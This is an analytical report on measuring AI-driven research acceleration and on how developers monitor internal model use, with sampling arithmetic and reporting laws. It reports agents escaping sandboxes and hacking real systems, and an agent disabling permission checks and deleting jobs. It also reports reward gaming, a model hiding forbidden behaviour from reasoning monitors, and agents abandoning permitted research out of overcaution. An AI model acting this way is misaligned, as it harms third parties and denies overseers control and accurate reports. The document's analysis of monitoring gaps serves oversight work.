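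In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the OpenAI figures to criticise forecasts based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that the model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI estimate already allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks.

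Some of this gap is to be expected. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and their time estimates come from generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters a great deal, because the agents with a 16-minute horizon at that rate still complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs the stricter figure, but an agent that succeeds on half its tasks may still save time if someone will check the result anyway.

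Anthropic uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy) to measure how much of its research and development work AI performs. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 26% of the measured work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached AL5. This measure is broader than a success rate for delegated tasks, but its results depend on how the company divides up its work and who assigns the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk.

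### Counting compute spent on AI-designed experiments

The share of experimental compute, or processing power, that goes to experiments designed by AI is a better measure of AI's influence on the direction of research than the number of tasks agents complete. An agent can complete thousands of tasks without influencing that direction at all. Researchers compete for compute, so if they give some to an agent's idea, they probably think it is promising.

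OpenAI's published figures do not quite measure this. In September it reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but it did not separate experiments designed by people from those designed by AI. The company also had much more compute than before. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

It can be difficult to decide whether a person or an AI designed an experiment. According to Infobae, one OpenAI researcher told the company that the main idea behind some work on GPT-6.2 Astra came from a human, but that it only began to work well after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change. A developer could require each launch record to state who proposed the hypothesis and who chose the settings, and allow "both" as an answer.

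This measure also goes up if agents run many pointless experiments, since those add to the share of compute spent on agents' designs. A developer should therefore also report how many AI-designed experiments led to a change in a main training run. Spending on agents has the same weakness as a measure. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, which shows that staff rely heavily on agents but not how much the agents' work helps them.

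### Comparing people with and without AI

A controlled comparison is the most direct way to find out whether AI makes people faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes one that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

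Most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The more lasting lesson is that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them, even just after using it.

The same trial would be harder to run now. Some researchers would refuse to do certain tasks without AI, probably the ones where it helps most, and leaving those tasks out would make AI look less useful than it is. It is also unclear how to time a task when one person supervises eight agents, each working on a different task. A developer could avoid both problems by giving a new model to some randomly chosen teams two weeks before the others and comparing what the teams finish. This would measure only the benefit of the new model over the old one, but that is often what the developer needs to know.

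### Asking the staff

Surveys are quick and can cover work that nobody has found another way to measure, but the wording of the questions matters. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much time they saved. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that she would otherwise never have bothered to make. AI saves her a lot of time compared with building it by hand, but the dashboard may be worth little.

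OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. People probably answer more carefully when they consider a trade than when they are asked for a multiplier, though the researchers didn't have to give anything up.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met this threshold.

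METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But following up only on the answers that implied more risk could bias the result even without pressure.

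The survey also made low-risk answers more likely. Participants read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the crucial question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see". The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was no chance.

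METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not think the survey supported it. It based its agreement on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating research. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting participants enter any percentage. It also said Anthropic should have published the original answers next to the revised ones.

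Even a perfectly worded survey of 16 people can't establish very much. If none of 16 randomly chosen staff members answers yes, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would answer yes is about 17%. If that share is p, the chance that all 16 answer no is (1−p)^16, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16).

One yes would raise the bound to about 26%, and five would raise it to about 55%. Anthropic would have needed 59 people, none answering yes, to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

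This bound applies to the share of staff who hold an opinion, not to the probability that the model can do the job. If everyone at the company underestimates the model for the same reason, surveying more of them won't correct the error.

### Why doubling productivity need not double progress

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An agent then makes coding eight times faster. The same work now takes her 22.5 hours, so she is about 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, she would be only twice as productive, because the other 20 hours would remain.

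Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. People can also reorganise their work to make more use of code that is easier to produce.

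If researchers do become twice as productive, they may still have to wait for the same computers. Suppose the rate at which they discover better methods depends equally on research labour, L, and compute for experiments, C:

rate of discovery = L^0.5 × C^0.5

Doubling L while C stays the same multiplies the rate by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. If half of all progress comes from better methods and the other half from training larger models, total progress would be 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5, or 1.2 times as fast as before. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and get only 20% more progress. These weights are illustrative, and the gain will be larger if ideas matter more than compute.

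The slowest parts of the work also change over time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. But better models can help build their successors, so a modest acceleration now could lead to a larger one later. A developer therefore needs to measure its overall progress directly instead of calculating it from staff productivity.

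### Measuring the overall rate of capability gain

One way to measure progress is to combine many benchmark scores into an index and track how fast it rises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering interviews and other internal data, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

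This ratio depends strongly on the choice of baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged progress may have been unusually slow during the earlier period. The ratio for OpenAI is much smaller, but it uses a different kind of baseline. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI ratio compares one company with a wider trend that may already have been speeding up. The two ratios therefore do not show that AI is helping Anthropic more than OpenAI.

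The index also underrepresents tasks whose answers are hard to check, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check. Those are also the easiest tasks to train a model on. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on compute, so its judgement on that point deserves more weight. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that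 METR found most informative, so outsiders have almost no way to check the 80% estimate. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Unlike a benchmark, it has no maximum score. But it measures only pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar values even though they came out almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Developers also divide text into pieces differently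 and test on different data, so their values aren't directly comparable. A developer could use perplexity to track its own pretraining, alongside an index of what its finished models can do.

### How Anthropic's August report changed the evidence

METR had also criticised the February report for concentrating on full automation. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, which could also be dangerous. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic did address speed, writing that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged.

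Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low" but was less confident in it than before, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

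By August there was better evidence than the opinions of 16 people, but it was less reassuring. It also exposed a problem with the threshold, which includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is just below two, but its confidence interval extends well to either side. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

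A developer should decide in advance what to do when a measurement is too uncertain to show whether it has crossed a threshold. A cautious rule is to act as soon as the upper end of the interval passes the threshold, which for an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would mean acting now. The developer would sometimes take precautions too early, but it wouldn't have to wait for certainty while its models kept improving.

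### Measuring safety work

Developers often measure safety work by the effort they put into it. OpenAI reported that the documented workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July, it used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work, according to Business Today. These figures help show whether a company is putting resources into safety, but a team could double its workweeks without making any safeguard stronger.

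Measuring the effect of restricting one model requires checking whether researchers switch to others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. The fall in Astra-class computing is relevant to a decision about securing Astra, but a decision about slowing research as a whole depends on the total.

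Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, meant to measure safety work by what it achieves. Anthropic grades its own progress towards the goals and replaces those it completes with new ones. Publishing the goals makes them harder to abandon quietly, but grading only works if each goal is specific enough that a failure to meet it would be clear.

Almost any work on monitoring would satisfy a goal like "improve monitoring of internal use". A better goal would be "by 1 October, review every internal agent session within 24 hours", with a note that 60% of sessions are currently reviewed in that time. If the developer reaches 85% by the deadline, it should grade the goal as missed and publish the 85% figure, so readers can see that it fell short but made a lot of progress.

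A team that can see in September that it will miss its goal may be tempted to change it. If "every session" becomes "most sessions", the developer can report a success in October. This would be the adapting aspiration level again, but changed deliberately. Sometimes there is a good reason to lower a goal, such as finding that staff time used for full review would protect people better elsewhere. One test is whether the developer would have made the same change if it had been on course to succeed. Whether or not the reason is good, it should keep the original goal and its grade on the public record and list the new goal separately.

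Replacing completed goals also has risks. If each new goal is a little easier than the last, the company can report a perfect record while attempting less and less. It may also stop checking a safeguard once the goal of building it is complete. Anthropic, for example, had already built its bioweapon filters when it left them off for some contractors' chats for eleven months. After completing a goal to build a safeguard, a company should therefore check regularly that the safeguard still works.

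Goals with calendar deadlines also become weaker as research speeds up. If capabilities improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a safeguard due in twelve months will arrive after almost two years of progress at the old rate. Deadlines can be tied to capabilities instead. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. A single developer could make each of its own goals due on a fixed date or before its models reach a certain capability, whichever comes first.

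## Monitoring risk in models used inside the company

A developer needs to know what its models are doing on its own systems, as well as how fast they are improving. It starts by listing the ways harm could occur and choosing indicators for each. It then keeps records of what models and staff do, takes a sample, filters the sample automatically and has people read what is left. Finally, it sends their findings to the teams that can fix any problems. A warning can get lost at any of these steps, often without anyone noticing.

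Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use and where that monitoring falls short.

### Listing the ways harm could occur

Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or tamper with training data so that a later misaligned model benefits. It could copy its own weights out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also damage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

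Staff use a list like this to decide what to look for, so harms missing from it get less attention. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm. The August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi considers this a serious gap, because much of the harm in OpenAI's recent incidents was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Good defences against the eight pathways are also little evidence of protection against a ninth, since Anthropic made its case with those eight in mind.

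As ai.rud.is notes, the August report doesn't have a separate chapter on hacking either, even though hacking led to the higher rating for misalignment. After each incident, a developer should check whether its list of harms included that kind, and add it if not.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues group indicators of risk by whether a model has the means to cause harm and conceal it, a motive, and an opportunity, given its access and the company's safeguards. They apply the same categories to insiders, meaning employees or contractors who might misuse, steal or tamper with a model.

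| | Indicators for a misbehaving model | Indicators for an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research and hacking tests; how much of its reasoning people can read | How much more the internal model helps with dangerous work than public models do; how well its safeguards resist pressure |
| Motive | Behaviour in staged tests where it appears to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour in real use | Results of security vetting; records of security violations |
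| Opportunity | What it can reach; who or what checks its work; how the safeguards perform when people attack them | Number of people at each level of access; logging; defences against outsiders who manipulate staff |

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent start jobs on its main training cluster. The agent's underlying model, test scores and record of good behaviour haven't changed, but it could now do much more damage, so the developer needs a new risk assessment.

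Evidence about means goes out of date fastest, because models keep getting more capable. Evidence about opportunity is strongest when people regularly try to defeat the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since very capable models with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. However, motive is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour. Delaney and colleagues recommend a low threshold for reporting misbehaviour in real use, so that the company records odd behaviour before anyone knows whether it matters.

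Training can also make an indicator less reliable. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, which is useful only if the model has no incentive to write it for the monitor. At Anthropic, that reasoning repeatedly leaked to the graders that score models during training. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, the leakage rate in affected training was 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. The leak may not be the cause, since Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, but Anthropic now has less reason to trust reasoning that looks innocent.

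The most useful indicator of how well a company monitors insiders may be how long unauthorised access lasts before anyone finds it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is fast, but the two weeks are better evidence of how well its monitoring works. Its security standard also does not cover sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

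Delaney and colleagues advise developers to give regulators the details of their insider defences in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use published details as a guide.

### Which records Anthropic reads

Some of Anthropic's safeguards act before a model can do damage, including sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, and classifiers that can block an action. Offline monitoring happens afterwards, so it can't prevent the first harmful act, but it can examine behaviour that nobody knew to block.

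Two offline monitors, both of them Claude models, read internal traffic. One sees only what the model produced, and the other also sees the prompt. ai.rud.is gives the share of each kind of traffic that they read:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
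| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Seeing the prompt matters because the output alone may not show whether an agent that deletes a folder, for example, is following instructions or going well beyond them. Roughly half of the text from common agent tools reaches the fuller monitor at some point.

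It makes sense to read more of the traffic in which an agent can do the most damage, but readers would then learn very little from a single figure for overall coverage. A developer could report 90% coverage by reading all of its harmless chat and none of its agents' work on the training cluster. Anthropic avoids this problem by breaking its coverage down by type.

Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all agentic use. It left the specific weaknesses out of what it published so that they would not end up in search results or training data. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

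### What a small sample can find

If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of events, it has a 99.8% chance of missing any one of them. With n independent events, the chance that it reads at least one is:

1 − 0.998^n

For one event this is 0.2%, and for ten it is about 2%. It reaches 50% only at 347 events. The same calculation for the other rates gives:

| Share sampled | Events needed for a 50% chance of reading one | Events needed for a 95% chance |
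|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 3,466 | 14,978 |

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. If AISI had read a random 0.2% of the runs, it would have had a 2% chance of reading at least one of those ten, and it would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

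Small samples work better against harm that takes many steps. Anthropic relies partly on this advantage in its August report. As thezvi summarises the argument, a model would have to plan or attempt sabotage so often that monitors would catch it at least once. This is plausible for a model that undermines research a little every day for months, but much less reassuring for one that needs to copy its weights out of the company only once. Developers therefore have to block acts like that in advance.

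The formula also assumes that each event is selected independently. If the monitor samples whole sessions instead, 347 harmful actions in one session share a single 0.2% chance of selection. A developer that samples sessions should therefore count sessions rather than events in this calculation.

A monitor may read a harmful event without recognising it as harmful. If it samples a share s of events and recognises a share r of the harmful ones it reads, its chance of catching at least one of n harmful events is 1 − (1 − sr)^n. With s at 0.2% and r at 50%, it takes 693 harmful events to reach a 50% chance of a catch, compared with 347 if the monitor recognised every harmful event it read. The chance may be lower than the formula gives because recognition failures tend to be correlated, and a monitor that cannot recognise one kind of sabotage will miss it every time.

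One of Anthropic's experiments shows how people can overlook a problem that is plainly on record. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but makes a model misaligned. One agent decided that this came too close to defeating safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, only refined the old ones, and wrote its decision in a notebook that all the agents shared. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores looked normal throughout. Three days later, someone opened the notebook because progress seemed slow. The agents had not tried to hide what they were doing, so catching the problem required someone to read the existing log rather than more logging.

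### From a flag to a human reviewer

After the monitors flag suspicious activity at Anthropic, a second automated stage removes false alarms. About 50 cases a week reach researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems.

The second stage is necessary to reduce false alarms, but it can also discard serious cases. Suppose the monitors check a million actions in a week, ten of which are serious. They flag nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand harmless actions, or about 1,000 false alarms. The second stage removes 96% of the false alarms and, by mistake, one of the serious cases. Reviewers receive about 48 cases, of which eight are serious. They would probably think the system was working well and would not know that it had missed two serious cases.

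The company can plant 20 realistic test cases among the week's traffic and count how many reach the reviewers. This is more efficient than checking a random sample of the rejected cases, because there are about 961 of those and reading 50 would give only a 5% chance of finding the serious one.

The number of cases that reviewers read is a poor indicator of risk. If a team can handle 50 a week and adjusts its filter to produce about that many, the number will stay near 50 even if misbehaviour doubles. The developer should also track how many flags the monitors raise before filtering. Overloaded reviewers miss more, so sending them every flag would not solve the problem.

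Reviewers can also misjudge the warnings they read. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. Reviewers should have to record why they dismiss a warning, so that colleagues can go back to it if a similar problem turns up later.

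### Returning findings to the teams

Monitoring findings are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that predated these habits, and changed the training environments that had caused them.

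By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and the teams that had built the environments used the pause to test and fix them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review.

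If staff discover a harmful act other than through monitoring, they should tell the monitoring team. The team should then find out whether the monitor never received the record, did not sample it, failed to recognise the act as harmful, or flagged it and someone dismissed the flag. Each failure has a different remedy. For example, raising the sampling rate does not help if the monitor never receives the record.

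### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic introduced classifiers to filter bioweapon content in May 2025. The Next Web reported that until April 2026, the company did not run them on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models. During those eleven months, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges. Only the companies that supplied the contractors had vetted them.

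The cause was a setting meant for internal testing, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who checked that record would have found no warnings from contractor traffic, whether or not the contractors had asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic's February risk report came out during the gap. It listed real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them among the safeguards against biological weapons, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". But Anthropic had left contractor traffic out of that assessment, so some 50,000 people were in practice exempt from the classifiers without the vetting the report described.

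After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 conversations that were not part of red-teaming, where testers deliberately ask for dangerous things. Anthropic reviewed all 62 and found no concerning misuse. It also argued that giving someone serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over several weeks.

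This is fairly reassuring, because anyone who spent weeks on such a project would have given Sonnet 5 many chances to detect it. However, this holds only if Sonnet 5 can identify these conversations and Anthropic kept the relevant transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of this risk, though no higher than "low".

### An agent with no log

In Anthropic's other failure, the company neither logged nor monitored an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of those agents deleted many jobs.

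Anthropic found out about the agents because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, which would be much less worrying than sabotage, but it has no log to check this. If the agent had quietly altered some results instead, Anthropic might never have learned about it.

The coverage rates in the August report do not apply to an agent like this, because they are percentages of recorded actions. A monitor with 25% coverage misses every unrecorded action, and those actions do not lower the reported rate. A developer can find such gaps by comparing its logs with a record that the logging system does not control. For example, if the computers that run its models generated 100 billion words in a day and the logs contain 93 billion, the developer should find out who or what produced the other 7 billion.

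Anthropic says its newer blocking controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. By the end of August, it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. However, it acknowledged in its stock market filing of 26 October that monitoring still did not cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

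### Searching old transcripts after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sandbox during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own past evaluations.

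On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how a Claude agent accidentally broke the computer it was supposed to attack in an exercise, which made its task impossible. The agent tried eight times to end the exercise but could not. It then found a stranger's machine, mistook it for part of the test, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information.

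Anthropic therefore assessed Opus 4.6 in its February risk report without knowing that an early version had broken into someone's computer the month before. The company considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, partly because the model tried to stop, so knowing about it might not have changed the rating. Even so, a statement in February that "we have seen no such incident" would have been much weaker evidence than readers would naturally assume.

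The search later found less dramatic cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had meddled with federal, state and local government websites during evaluations. In a related case, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the police had marked the tip as spam.

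The four break-ins came from sessions with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so these were not all brief lapses that a careful observer could easily have missed. Anthropic said its monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, all the hacking incidents were in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, since AISI and other outside organisations ran the tests.

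thezvi draws a harsher conclusion. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, yet it noticed these incidents only after a competitor had a similar one. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on the absence of alarms. On the other hand, Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could find out what had happened months later, which was impossible for the agent with no log.

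A developer can search its old records again whenever it builds a better monitor or learns of a new kind of misbehaviour, without waiting for a competitor's accident. The results would also show how much the earlier monitor had missed.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task is possible. In January, the task became impossible only after the model had started, so checking again during the run might have prevented some trouble.

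### When silence is evidence

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone misused a model last month, and its monitor would catch 90% of such misuse without raising false alarms. If the monitor was running and raised no alarm, the chance of misuse falls to about 1%. If the monitor was off, the chance stays at 10%. If there was no alarm but the developer is only 70% sure that the monitor was running, the chance falls to about 4%.

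Coverage makes a similar difference. If the misuse consisted of a single exchange and the monitor read only 0.2% of exchanges, a month without alerts would reduce the estimated probability of misuse only from 10% to 9.98%, even if the monitor made no errors on the exchanges it read.

Before a developer takes a lack of alerts as a good sign, it needs evidence that the monitor was running on the traffic in question. One way to get this evidence is to send a harmless test message that the monitor should flag. If the monitor normally catches 90% of these tests and the developer sends one a day, three misses in a row will happen by chance only about once every three years. Treating three misses in a row as a fault would have revealed Anthropic's classifier gap within days instead of eleven months. But the tests have to follow the same route as the traffic being monitored. Tests sent through Anthropic's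 public product would have kept passing while the contractors' traffic went unchecked.

A sudden lack of flags can also be a warning. Some of the contractor traffic came from red-teamers, who should have triggered the classifiers fairly often. Anyone who wasn't expecting those flags would not have noticed they were missing.

Blocking and logging also need separate controls. A developer may have good reasons to exempt certain staff from a classifier's blocking, but it can still record what the classifier would have blocked. Turning off logging should require approval from someone outside the team requesting it, and logging should resume automatically on a set date.

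Outside reviewers need evidence of whether a monitor was on as much as the developer does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version. Reviewers who have only a report can test its reasoning, but they can't check the monitor's status for themselves.

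A weekly summary of "no serious incidents" leaves out most of what its reader needs to know. A better summary might add that the monitor read 0.2% of this kind of traffic, was off for three hours that week and caught six of seven planted tests, and that 4% of the company's model use was not logged. With those figures, an executive can see that the result is weak evidence of safety and can ask about the three-hour gap and the unlogged use.

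## Preparing compliance reports on risk and incidents

California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to report some of what their monitoring finds to a government by set deadlines. Developers also make their own promises about reporting, and researchers recommend going further. The difference between these matters because a developer can be fined for missing a legal deadline but not for ignoring a recommendation. In California, a promise becomes a legal duty if a large developer includes it in a published safety framework, because the state requires large developers to follow those frameworks.

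### What the three regimes require

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, and set up a working group to find another approach.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the reporting duties apply only to large developers, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic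 report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in that report.

New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, so the two now have nearly the same wording. The amending bill, published in January (New York State Assembly, 2026), keeps California's thresholds but shortens the main deadline for reporting incidents and gives the state more control over the schedule.

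The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and companies that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
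| Who | Large frontier developers; all frontier developers for incidents and new-model reports | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Companies that have signed, for models with systemic risk |
| Internal use | A public framework, and confidential summaries of risk assessments | The same | A description of how the company uses the model, including to build or check other models |
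| Regular reports | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts | A new assessment of the most capable models on the market every six months, with exceptions |
| New model | A public report on or before release | The same | A report to regulators before the model goes on the market |
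| Incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |

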